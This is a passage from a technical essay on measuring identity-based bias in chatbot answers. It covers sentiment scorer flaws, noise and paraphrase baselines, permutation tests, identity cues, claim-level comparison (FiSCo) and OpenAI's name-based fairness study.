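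Dialect causes a similar problem. "There ain't nothing wrong with that" is reassuring, but a scorer that cancels the two negatives will classify it as a complaint. Wald and Pfahler (2023) note in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* that toxicity classifiers often give high scores to African American Vernacular English. If a chatbot adapts to a user's dialect, the scorer may score this friendly adjustment as a colder tone.

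Sentiment classifiers can give lower scores to unfamiliar text in general. Barriere and Cifuentes machine-translated tweets into Basque and Maori, languages their sentiment classifier had not been trained on. The lower the probability the underlying language model assigned to a text, the more likely the classifier was to label it negative, with correlations of 0.25 for Basque and 0.35 for Maori. For English tweets, the correlation was slightly negative. An answer with many Arabic or Hindi terms might show a milder version of this effect. Word lists have a different problem, since they may rate "blessing" as positive but have no entry for an equivalent expression from another religion.

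Most chatbot prose is also polite and encouraging, whatever the content. Kardkovács and colleagues found that 78% to 93% of the test sentences they first generated were positive, and they had to ask explicitly for negative ones. Phrases such as "happy to help" can hide a difference in tone by pushing every score toward 1. If courteous phrases add 8 to VADER sums of 2 and −2, the gap between the scores shrinks from 0.92 to 0.09, although the advice is unchanged. Removing standard greetings and closings before scoring would help, unless they are friendlier for some groups than for others.

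### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Masking identity words removes the most obvious cause of a false gap. If "students" and "the working poor" both become "XYZ", the two sentences about good news get the same score. But the rest of the answer still contains words associated with the identity. An answer for a worker with a disability may mention pain or discrimination, and one for a student may mention opportunity. These words can affect the score even in a purely factual sentence.

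Trained models can also react to words that a dictionary treats as neutral, and testing a list of identity words would not reveal this. *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts* (Garg, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that commonly used models showed a positive or negative bias on 39.25% of 400 such words. Further training on sentiment increased the number.

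Scoring each sentence separately reduces the problem of long answers and shows which sentences produce a gap, but it can also make a label's effect on the score more visible. If the word "poor", with a value of −2, appears once in a 20-sentence answer whose other words add up to 20, it lowers the score of the whole answer by only 0.004. With sentence scoring, if "poor" appears next to "good", it lowers that sentence's score by 0.47 and the average over all 20 sentences by 0.02. Real differences in tone also become more visible, so sentence scoring is usually still worthwhile, preferably with masking. It doesn't solve the problem of attitude, and it can lose context when one sentence changes the meaning of another.

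Using two different kinds of scorer, such as a word list and a trained classifier, can reveal when a result depends on the scorer. In the disability test, VADER mainly penalized clinical terms and TextBlob only everyday ones, so an evaluator who used both would have noticed the discrepancy. Agreement between scorers is only limited evidence that a result is sound, because they can share a bias. Most of the sentiment systems in the 2018 competition favored European American names, even though different teams had built them.

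*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) labelled sentiment by majority vote among two commercial classifiers and the language model DeepSeek-V3. The majority label matched the human label for 83.5% of 200 sentences. The overall rate doesn't show whether the 33 errors were spread evenly across identities, so a human check should report errors for each identity separately.

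The most direct remedy is to run the fixed-text swap test with the sentiment scorer, on copies of one answer that differ only in their identity words, and subtract the gaps it finds. Here is an example with three readers:

| Reader | Mean score of real answers | Score of identical text | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Senior | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Working poor | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

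The scorer gives the working-poor copy 0.20 less than the others, so the evaluator adds 0.20 to that reader's mean. The range falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the senior now has the least positive answers. The evaluator has to make this correction before calculating the range, because subtracting the range on identical text from the range on real answers would give 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 and hide the senior's lower score.

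A correction measured on one text may not fit another. In the example with "poor", the same label shifts the score of a short sentence by 0.47 and that of a long answer by 0.004, so a correction measured on short templates could be about 100 times too large. It is better to use the real answers. With three readers, the evaluator makes three copies of each answer, one with each label, and averages their scores. Because every average covers the same three labels, the differences between averages no longer depend on which label the chatbot used. For nine identities, this means scoring 81 texts per bundle, but the chatbot doesn't need to generate any new answers.

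The copies still differ in topic. If only the senior's answer discusses illness, all its copies will too, and any penalty for the topic remains in the corrected score. The evaluator can estimate that penalty by writing matter-of-fact sentences about illness, pensions, internships and other topics that differ between the answers, and comparing their scores. If "Medicare covers some hospital care" scores well below "Some firms offer summer internships", part of the gap between seniors and students may come from the topic rather than from how warmly the language model addresses them.

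## Separating an identity effect from chance and wording

Even with a perfect scorer, part of the difference between the answers a chatbot gives to a senior and to a student may have nothing to do with age. A chatbot rarely writes the same long answer twice, and a small change to the wording of a prompt can change the answer even if it doesn't change the question. To isolate the effect of identity, an evaluator has to measure how much the answers vary when the identity stays the same.

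### Subtracting within-identity noise

The simplest check is to send exactly the same prompt several times and apply the dispersion formula to the repeated answers. With R answers for each of the n identities in a bundle, Haque and colleagues define the within-identity noise as

$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\left(1 - z_i^{(a)}\cdot z_i^{(b)}\right)$$

where z_i⁽ᵃ⁾ is the rescaled embedding of the a-th answer for identity i. They subtract N from the dispersion D and replace any negative result with zero, so the corrected score is max{0, D − N}. If there is only one answer per prompt, they report D and mark the corrected score as unavailable.

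The subtraction has a geometric meaning. Let μ_i be the average embedding that the model would produce for identity i over endless repeats. An answer for identity i and an answer for identity j then lie 1 − μ_i · μ_j apart on average, and two answers for identity i lie 1 − ‖μ_i‖² apart. Averaged over all pairs of identities, the difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[D - N] = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

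The corrected score is zero if all identities have the same average embedding, and positive otherwise. Like any comparison of averages, it can therefore miss a group whose answers are split between two extremes.

Averaging the noise over identities can hide that some groups may get less consistent answers than others. When Zhong and colleagues imitated each group's writing style, the unpredictability of the answers was 0.69 for the style attributed to Black women, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for those attributed to Black men, White women and White men. Erratic advice is a legitimate reason for a user to complain, but subtracting the noise treats it as harmless. It is better to report the noise for each identity as well as the average.

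### Why negative results should stay negative

D and N are both estimates from a limited number of answers. If identity makes no difference, D − N will come out slightly above zero in some bundles and slightly below in others, and the errors will cancel in the average. Replacing the negative results with zero removes the downward errors and keeps the upward ones. If the error is normal with standard deviation σ, the average score with no real effect is

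$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, X)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\sigma$$

Suppose σ is 0.05 and the evaluator averages 42 bundles with independent errors. Without the cut at zero, the average will be about 0, give or take 0.008. With the cut, it will be about 0.02, give or take 0.005, which looks like a small but well-established identity effect. Adding more bundles makes the false effect look even more certain, because the margin of error shrinks while the average stays near 0.02.

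The bias also affects comparisons between models. When identity has no effect, a model with σ = 0.05 still gets an average score of 0.02, and one with σ = 0.01 gets only 0.004, so the more erratic model appears to treat groups less equally. The bias is much smaller when the true effect is large, and is only 0.08σ when the true effect equals σ.

The evaluator can easily fix this by keeping the negative values, averaging them with the rest, and setting a negative average to zero only at the end, if at all. A negative value for one bundle usually means that the evaluator collected too few answers to measure a small effect. It doesn't mean that identity made the answers more alike.

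### Shuffling identity labels

The evaluator also needs to know how large D − N has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An ordinary t-test on the distances is unsuitable because it treats them as independent, and the same answers are used in many pairs. Five answers for each of nine identities make 45 answers and 990 pairs, of which 900 combine answers for different identities and 90 combine answers for the same identity.

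The 990 distances between pairs of the 45 answers are not independent, because each answer is used in 44 of them. A single refusal therefore affects 44 distances. A t-test that treats the distances as independent observations will greatly understate the uncertainty.

A permutation test solves this by shuffling whole answers instead of distances. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a version for two prompts, an original and a changed one:

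1. Collect k answers to each prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity for every pair of answers to the original prompt, and for every pair that combines an answer to the original with an answer to the changed prompt.
3. Measure how far these two sets of similarities differ. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Call the result T.
4. Pool all 2k answers, deal them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this B times.
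5. Count the shuffles that produce a value of at least T, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + B}$$

If the change to the prompt had no effect, the labels on the answers are arbitrary, and the real grouping should look like any of the shuffled ones. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the real grouping as one of the possible groupings, so p can never be zero. If none of 999 shuffles reaches T, p is 0.001. The shuffles reuse the same answers, so the chatbot doesn't have to generate new ones.

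*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the method, assumes that the similarity scores themselves are interchangeable. The 2025 version drops this assumption because the scores are correlated. An evaluator who uses the earlier version risks the same false confidence as with the t-test.

The procedure extends to a response bundle. The evaluator shuffles the nine identity labels over the 45 answers and recalculates D − N each time, with D averaged over all pairs of answers that have different labels. The evaluator should shuffle labels only among answers to the same question, because answers to different questions differ for reasons other than identity.

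Shuffling the identity labels also works for sentiment disparity. The evaluator keeps each answer's sentiment score fixed, shuffles the labels, and recalculates the range of the identity means. Every shuffled range also covers nine identities, so the test accounts for the tendency of longer identity lists to produce larger ranges.

Very small samples can't produce a significant result. With two identities and three answers each, there are only 20 ways to divide the answers between them. Swapping the two groups leaves D − N unchanged, so the real grouping always ties with at least one other, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With five answers each, there are 252 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

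### What a non-significant result leaves open

A non-significant result means that the test detected no shift with this scorer and this number of answers. As Rauba and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the model's answers follow the same distribution, because the test detects only differences that affect the similarity scores.

In their own experiments, whether a role had a significant effect depended on the embedding model and the distance measure. They put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question and expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. Switching from the Jensen–Shannon divergence to the energy distance also made all four significant.

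The most likely explanation is that the medical roles changed the answers slightly and some versions of the test were too weak to detect the change. With the three other embedding models, the effect sizes for these roles were between 0.02 and 0.09, compared with 0.23 to 0.48 for the comedian and child roles. An evaluator should therefore report the size of a shift together with its p-value.

Effect size alone can also mislead, because a divergence can't be negative and random variation raises it. For GPT-4, the four medical roles had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, and none was significant. The comedian role had a highly significant effect size of 0.32.

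Long prompts can also hide an effect. When Rauba and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens, none of the eight roles, including the comedian and the child, had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens. A user who mentions being a senior citizen next to a long news article may likewise have little influence on the answer. That result would apply to long prompts, but it would be weak evidence of how the same chatbot treats seniors who ask short questions.

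### When a paraphrase changes as much as the identity

Repeated answers to one prompt measure only random variation, not how the model reacts to a change of wording, and every identity edit also changes the wording. Lowering the temperature doesn't help because, although it can reduce the random variation almost to zero, any reaction to an edit then looks like an identity effect.

Harmless edits to a question often change a model's answers. In their 2024 experiments, Rauba and colleagues paraphrased questions and counted how often the answers shifted significantly, which should happen about 5% of the time by chance. The share was 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4, 25% for Llama-3.1-8B and 33% for Gemma-2-9B. These figures varied widely between runs and come from the version of the test with the doubtful assumption.

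*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes this a general objection to counterfactual prompts. Changing "he" to "she" alters the patient's gender, but it also alters the tokens the model reads, so an observed effect could come from either. The paper proposes comparing the identity edit with a paraphrase baseline, which rewords the prompt about as much but keeps its meaning, to see whether the identity edit has a larger effect.

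One test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender mattered. Each question had two altered copies. One swapped the patient's gender, and in the other GPT-5.2 paraphrased a sentence, changing a similar share of the tokens. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the gender swap and in 14.1% after the paraphrase. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

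The first figure alone might have suggested that the model was badly biased by gender. A 70-billion-parameter version did show a small gender effect, 7.4% against 6.0% (p = 0.04), so some effects can remain after comparison with the baseline.

When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens reworded in a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. Comparing a one-word identity edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the effect of identity, and comparing a long identity description with a light paraphrase would overstate it.

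### Chance and wording are different hurdles

Yang and colleagues then re-examined *MedPerturb*, an earlier study that reported that language models reacted more than clinicians to a patient's gender and writing style. They asked two Llama 3.1 models three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patient descriptions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as lab tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colorful language such as "really" and exclamations.

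Four edits, three questions and two models make 24 combinations. Each was tested against the paraphrase baseline on five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after a correction for multiple tests, all of them for colorful language in the smaller model and none for gender. These 5 results come from only 2 of the 24 combinations, because several tests measured the same answers in different ways.

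Yang and colleagues collected 10 answers per prompt and ran a permutation test to check against chance alone. In this test, 14 of the 24 combinations exceeded the sampling noise, but 12 of those did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The 12 included the gender swap on two questions for the larger model.

That suggests that an evaluator who subtracts only within-identity noise would report many effects that rewording alone can produce. The exact number is uncertain because the two kinds of test also differed in other ways. The noise test used sampled answers to detect any difference between two prompts, while the paraphrase tests relied partly on the model's internal probabilities and were used to detect whether the identity edit had a larger average effect than paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how much each difference contributed.

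A control test suggests that the method is not too strict to detect an effect. The patient's gender was swapped and the models were asked, "Is this patient male?" The answers changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the baseline. Adding a year to the patient's age, which shouldn't affect that question, had almost no effect.

### The gender effect in biographies

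The method also revealed a subtler bias. Yang and colleagues showed two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person in a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. For an undecided model, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%.

The models usually gave one profession such a high probability that the answer stayed the same. The gender swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The bias was clear only because the researchers could see the answer probabilities and measured the direction of each change.

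The main weakness of comparing totals is that they don't show the direction of the changes. Suppose a paraphrase changes 140 of 1,000 treatment decisions, 70 toward more treatment and 70 toward less. If changing male patients to female also changes 140 decisions, but all toward less treatment, the totals are identical even though the model is biased against women. The MedQA percentages can't rule out this pattern.

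The same doubt applies to another result in the paper. On 70 decision scenarios from *DiscrimEval*, a benchmark for discrimination, the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" rose by an average of 1.00 when the person described was changed from a 60-year-old White man to a Black man of the same age. None of 14 such comparisons, which also covered gender and age, was significant against the paraphrase baseline. However, these tests measured only the size of the changes, not their direction. The average shift of 1.00 toward "yes" should be tested for direction before anyone dismisses it as sensitivity to wording.

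Semantic dispersion is more exposed to this problem than sentiment disparity because it has no direction. Sentiment disparity is a difference between two group means, so its sign shows which group's mean is higher.

### A paraphrase baseline for free text

The most sensitive measures in Yang and colleagues' study compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answer options. Free text has no such options, and some companies don't release the probabilities, so anyone evaluating chatbot advice has to measure distances between sampled answers instead.

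To estimate how much the answers vary without a change of identity, an evaluator can keep the identity fixed and vary the wording. For a bundle of nine identities, the evaluator writes nine versions of the senior citizen's prompt, for example by replacing "news article" with "news story" or "impacts" with "affects". The dispersion of the nine answers, W, is the paraphrase baseline. Repeating this for a few other identities would show whether W depends on the identity chosen.

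Suppose the results are D = 0.20, N = 0.12 and W = 0.18. The identities add 0.08 beyond chance but only 0.02 beyond rewording. The evaluator should subtract N or W but not both, because W already includes the chance variation in the answers to the nine paraphrases. To test the remaining 0.02, the evaluator can calculate D − W for each of many questions and check whether the average is above zero. Yang and colleagues use a paired t-test for this kind of comparison.

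Stating an identity adds text, so a baseline that also adds text makes more sense when the comparison is with the identity-free prompt. Yang and colleagues also tried adding an irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." The style edits often had a significantly larger effect than this sentence, but most of those differences were no longer significant when the edits were compared with paraphrases of similar size. The added sentence should therefore be about as long as the identity statement. Such a baseline would help interpret results like Tan and Lee's, in which almost any description of a character changed the replies.

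Paraphrases may also change the meaning. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a patient's "somewhat intense ache" becomes a "fairly intense ache", which a doctor might well read as slightly worse. Such changes make the baseline too high, so the test can miss a real identity effect. Someone should therefore read the paraphrases before the evaluator relies on them.

Large edits are also hard to match closely. When the target was to change more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of it, and the rest changed too little. For the gender edits, 98% were close enough.

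Even a perfect baseline changes only how we explain a difference in answers. If a woman and a man get different diagnoses, the difference matters to both of them, even if swapping in a synonym could have had the same effect. A large variation from wording (W) is therefore a reason to make the model more stable, whether or not the difference between identities (D) exceeds it.

### Labels, names and interviews

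An evaluator can convey an identity in several ways, which differ in more than wording. "I am a Hispanic woman" makes the identity prominent, while the surname Garcia only hints at it and may also suggest a country or a social class.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested how much the form of the prompt matters. They had five open models write self-descriptions and social media bios as people from 15 combinations of race and gender. The prompts gave the identity as a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a plain label ("a Hispanic woman") or a survey-style category ("a person of gender female"). They assigned the role by direct instruction ("You are…"), in the third person ("Think of…") or through an interview in which the character had already answered questions about race and gender.

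The researchers removed demographic words repeated from the prompt, then looked for words much more common for one group than for White people or men. Examples included "resilience" for Black characters and "heritage" for several non-White groups. In all five models, names and the interview format produced the fewest such words.

Using names instead of plain labels, and interviews instead of direct instructions, also narrowed the gaps between groups. Lutz and colleagues measured these gaps by the standard deviation of the word counts across groups. It was 3.2 to 11.4 words lower with names, depending on the model, and 2.6 to 10.0 words lower with interviews. On other measures, the gaps shrank consistently in only two of the models.

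The form of the cue also affected which language the answers were in. Although all prompts were in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic characters were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups. When the prompts used names or interviews, the rate was close to zero. A switch to Spanish would probably shift an answer's embedding as much as a large change in content would, so a few such answers could dominate a dispersion score.

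Names and interviews also tended to make the texts about each group more varied, measured by the average distance between their embeddings. This raises within-identity noise, so the choice of cue can change both D and N.

The models in this study spoke as the character, whereas a chatbot speaks to the user, so effects on advice may be smaller or simply different. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), a related study, compares four cues to the user's identity (first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels) on health, salary and legal tasks. As the title indicates, conclusions about bias were inconsistent across the cues.

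Names may produce lower scores because they are a fairer test of ordinary use, or because the model fails to recognize the intended group, so lower scores alone don't justify choosing them. Lutz and colleagues found that some surnames associated with Black Americans led models to write about people in France, such as a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris. The evaluator should use the cues that real users give and report a separate score for each. A gap that appears with labels, names and earlier conversations is much better evidence of an identity effect than a gap that appears with only one of them.

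The effect of dialect is especially hard to separate from the effect of wording, because the wording is the identity cue. Translating the prompt into standard English would remove both. The natural baseline is how much the answers vary across several prompts in the same dialect. Zhong and colleagues' rewritten prompts would allow this comparison.

### Few templates and many scores

A result can also depend on the particular prompts, settings and scorers that an evaluator happens to choose. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, demonstrated this with GPT-2 and GPT-3. They divided the average sentiment of texts about women by that of texts about men, so a ratio above 1 means that the texts about women were more positive. For GPT-3, with continuations of 10 tokens, they found:

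| Prompts | VADER | DistilBERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from Wikipedia (BOLD) | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Short templates, such as "The woman is the most" | 0.98 | 1.39 |

VADER favors women on the Wikipedia openings and very slightly favors men on the templates, and the classifier does the reverse. Each prompt had only five continuations, so chance may explain some of this disagreement. Still, a researcher who picked one scorer and one set of prompts could have reported a clear advantage for women or none.

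Sampling choices also changed the measured differences between groups. In GPT-2's 10-token continuations, texts about men were more toxic than texts about women at a temperature of 0.6, but less toxic at 1.0. Texts about Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as those about Hinduism after 10 tokens, but 3.8 times as toxic after 40. When Akyürek and colleagues kept only the most toxic of 20 continuations per prompt, texts about Hispanic Americans were 32% more toxic than those about European Americans, but the difference was 5% when they kept the 10 most toxic. These models are old, but evaluators today still have to choose the length, the temperature and the number of answers.

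*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) shows how a small set of templates and a weak test can produce very small p-values. Veldanda gave five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, decisions about people in hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk, and asked the models to explain them. Each of the 80 templates had two versions that implied different demographic groups, mostly through names, so the five models produced 400 pairs of explanations. Veldanda compared the pairs on eight measures, such as length, VADER sentiment and hedging, and found significant differences on all eight, with p-values below 10⁻⁶².

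These figures come from a test of whether the absolute differences were greater than zero. An absolute difference is above zero whenever two texts get different scores, so 400 pairs that all differ always give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷, even if the differences are due to chance. The tiny p-values therefore show only that the explanations were rarely identical.

The effect sizes have the same flaw. Veldanda divides the average absolute difference by its standard deviation and calls 0.8 or more a large effect. This ratio is 1.32 for normally distributed noise with no group difference, which is higher than any of the values reported for the eight measures (0.46 to 0.86).

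The signed differences are more informative. For sentiment, the average absolute gap was 0.364 on VADER's scale, but the average signed gap was only 0.01 to 0.04 for gender, race, age, religion and combined identities. Gaps favoring one group nearly cancelled those favoring the other. Sensitivity to any change of name would produce the same pattern. Replacing one White man's name with another's would provide the missing baseline.

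Religion had the largest average effect size, 0.82, based on 40 pairs from only 8 templates given to 5 models. Muslim applicants got explanations with fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants in 62% of the pairs (p = 0.03). But the pairs are not independent, since an oddly worded template can affect all five models in the same way. If each template counted as one observation, a sign test would be significant only if all eight showed a difference in the same direction, because seven out of eight gives p = 0.07. Veldanda also treats the religion result as preliminary.

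To tell an identity effect from an effect of wording, an evaluator needs more templates rather than more answers to the same ones. Extra answers reduce the noise within each template, but they can't show whether the result holds for a new wording. To estimate the margin of error, the evaluator can resample whole templates, keeping all the answers to each one together. Leaving out one template at a time also helps, because it shows whether the result depends on any single template.

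Testing many scores also makes false positives more likely. Eight measures across five demographic dimensions give 40 results. If the tests were sound and there were no real effects, an average of two would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. An evaluator can limit this by choosing one main score and one main comparison before seeing the answers. They can still explore the other results and check anything surprising on templates that weren't used to find it.

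## Claim comparison, model graders and human raters

After ruling out chance and wording, an evaluator must also check whether people would agree with the scores. Huang and colleagues compared sentiment scores with human ratings in 2019, but only on short texts. For longer answers, researchers have tried two methods that come closer to how a person reads: splitting the answers into claims and checking which ones they share, or using a language model to compare the answers directly. Both match human judgment fairly well on some tasks, but they take far more computation than embeddings and introduce their own errors.

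### Comparing answers claim by claim

Xu and colleagues call their method FiSCo, short for Fine-grained Semantic Comparison. It compares two groups of answers, such as ten answers for students and ten for seniors:

1. A language model splits each answer into short factual claims.
2. For every pair of answers, a language model checks whether the other answer supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither.
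3. The similarity of the pair is the share of all its claims that the other answer supports.
4. A t-test compares the similarities between the groups with those within each group. If p is below 0.05, FiSCo reports a difference.

In symbols, the similarity of two answers is

$$S = \frac{C_E}{C_E + C_N + C_C}$$

where C_E is the number of supported claims, C_C the number of contradicted claims and C_N the number that are neither, counted over both answers.

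Suppose the student's answer to the jobs-report question contains four claims and the senior's contains six. Both say that hiring has slowed, that wages are still rising and that interest rates may fall. The student's answer adds a claim about entry-level jobs, and the senior's adds one each about savings, part-time work and prices. Each answer supports three of the claims in the other, so S = (3 + 3)/(4 + 6) = 0.6.

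Now suppose each reader gets two answers. The student's two answers have a similarity of 0.8, the senior's two have 0.7, and the four pairs that combine a student answer with a senior answer average 0.55. The two same-reader pairs average 0.75, so answers for different readers are on average 0.20 less similar than answers for the same reader. This is the same reasoning as subtracting within-identity noise from semantic dispersion.

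Comparing claims can reveal differences that embedding similarity understates. Xu and colleagues give the example of a female software engineer who plans a master's degree in computer science and a male mechanical engineer who plans one in engineering management. SimCSE, an embedding model, gives the two sentences a similarity of 0.84, while claim comparison gives 0.27. However, the sentences also describe different kinds of engineer, so the difference in degrees may not explain the whole gap between the scores.

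A long answer still dilutes a single change. If two answers have 20 claims each and differ only in one reversed recommendation, 38 of the 40 claims have support, so the similarity is 0.95 and the distance is 0.05, compared with 0.01 in the earlier example with averaged embeddings. The formula also treats a contradiction the same as an omission, so the evaluator should list contradicted claims separately to show where the advice conflicts.

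### Agreement with people on single comparisons

To test the similarity measure, Xu and colleagues showed professional annotators three answers to the same question. The annotators chose which of two answers was closer in meaning to the third, or called them equally close. The table shows how often each method made the same choice, and how it did on 600 artificial pairs:

| Method | Human-labeled comparisons | Artificial pairs |
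|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| SBERT embeddings | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| SimCSE embeddings | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Claim comparison | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Random guessing among three options would be right a third of the time. But two similarity scores are almost never exactly equal, so most methods effectively choose between two options, and guessing between those would be right a little under half the time. TF-IDF, which Haque and colleagues use for their dispersion scores, is better than guessing but disagrees with people in 38% of cases.

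The choice of embedding model matters more here than the switch to claims. Moving from TF-IDF to SimCSE gains 15 percentage points, and moving from SimCSE to claims gains 3, or about 11 cases out of 383. With that many cases, each method's score has a margin of error of about 4 points. Xu and colleagues report a significant advantage for claims, but they name SentenceT5, which scored 0.75, as the runner-up instead of SimCSE. The claim method's larger lead on the artificial pairs is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o made those pairs by altering individual claims, which suits a method that compares claims.

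The human labels are also uncertain. Two annotators labeled each case, with modest agreement (a kappa of 0.395). A third person settled disagreements, and the team dropped cases still unresolved after three rounds, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. The appendix reports 362 fully labeled cases rather than 383, and it also describes 383 cases labeled by language models, so people may not have labeled all 383.

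### Planted differences between groups

A second test checked whether each method could tell two groups of answers apart. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two sets of ten answers for one persona and a third set for a different persona. A good method should find no difference between the first two sets, but should find that each differs from the third.

The overall score is the average of a method's accuracy on same-persona and different-persona comparisons, so a method that always gave the same verdict would score 0.50. Bouchard's sentiment metric scored 0.50, the sentiment metric of Huang and colleagues 0.61, cosine similarity between embeddings 0.65 and FiSCo 0.70. BLEU, a simple count of shared word sequences, scored 0.67, closer to FiSCo than cosine similarity was.

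Huang and colleagues' metric rarely raised a false alarm but found only about 29% of the planted differences. Most of the answers were neutral or positive whatever they advised, so their tone revealed little about their content. The results for cosine similarity and FiSCo depended on the attribute:

| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine: differences found | 60% | 17% | 67% |
| Cosine: false alarms | 15% | 2% | 42% |
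| FiSCo: differences found | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| FiSCo: false alarms | 37% | 33% | 34% |

Cosine similarity did slightly better than FiSCo overall on gender (0.73 against 0.70) and clearly worse on age and race. On age, it almost never reported a difference, so a less strict cutoff might have found many more. Comparing the methods by AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, would be fairer.

The planted differences involved more than identity. In a career-planning question, the woman was a recent graduate with excellent grades, and the man was middle-aged with more than ten years of relevant experience. Good advice for these two people should differ. The test therefore shows that FiSCo can often detect a large difference in content, but not that it can detect subtle bias.

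FiSCo's false alarms are a bigger problem. A valid test at the 0.05 level should flag about 5% of same-persona comparisons, but FiSCo flagged about 35%. Some of the false alarms may arise because the t-test treats the 190 pairs formed from 20 answers as independent, but the two sets of answers could also have differed in how GPT-4o produced them. A permutation test would help distinguish these explanations.

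At these rates, most alarms would be false unless real differences were common. If 10 of 100 questions had a difference as large as the planted ones, FiSCo would detect 7 or 8 of them and raise about 31 false alarms, so about one alarm in five would be correct.

This casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' ranking of nine models using FiSCo. The share of prompts flagged ranged from 5% for Claude 3 Sonnet on gender to 37% for Mistral 7B on race. Of the 27 results, only the 37% exceeds the false-alarm rate for the same attribute in the persona test. The false-alarm rate may have been lower in the ranking because the models ran at a temperature of 0, but only a same-group comparison of those answers could confirm this.

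Xu and colleagues also describe FiSCo as the most stable method, with a spread of ±0.005 compared with ±0.062 for cosine. Those figures match the spread of the three averages for gender, age and race. FiSCo therefore did about equally well on each attribute, but this doesn't show that a new set of questions would give the same result. With so few questions (82 according to the main text, 30 according to the appendix), the real margin of error is probably several points.

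The similarity scores also depend on which model checks the claims. When Xu and colleagues replaced Llama 3 70B with three other language models on 400 pairs of answers, the new scores had a rank correlation of only 0.50 to 0.57 with the originals. An evaluator who changes the checker could therefore get a noticeably different list of suspicious answers.

### Names in real chats

Neither dispersion nor claim comparison shows whether a difference fits a stereotype. In an OpenAI study, Eloundou and colleagues had a language model judge this using real ChatGPT prompts. The identity cue was the user's name, which ChatGPT had access to in about 15% of chats.

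"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" uses 1.1 million distinct prompts, most of them sorted into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. Six OpenAI models answered the first message of a chat under different user names. The gender comparison used 30 common American names, and 320 other names covered men and women in four racial or ethnic groups. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o then judged whether a harmful stereotype would result from giving answer 1 to a woman and answer 2 to a man, from the reverse, or from neither.

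Chance alone can produce a pair that looks stereotyped. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes:

$$h = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reversed stereotype})$$

In the earlier example of the ambiguous request for "ECE" projects, if women and men each get education projects half the time, 25% of pairs give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and 25% do the opposite, so h = 0. If women get education projects 50% of the time and men 5%, the first pairing has a rate of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and the opposite pairing has a rate of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so h = 0.45. Unlike dispersion, the sign of h shows which group gets education projects more often.

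On a random sample of English chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The grader found no significant differences in quality, such as accuracy or clarity, between genders or races.

Eloundou and colleagues also used GPT-4o in a more exploratory way. It read seven prompts at a time with their pairs of answers, described recurring differences in a few words, and then checked each description on a much larger sample. For example, it judged the answers for female names to use simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. With 100,000 prompts, even gaps this small are statistically significant, but readers might not notice them. The researchers regard these results as a proof of concept.

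### Where the grader and people disagree

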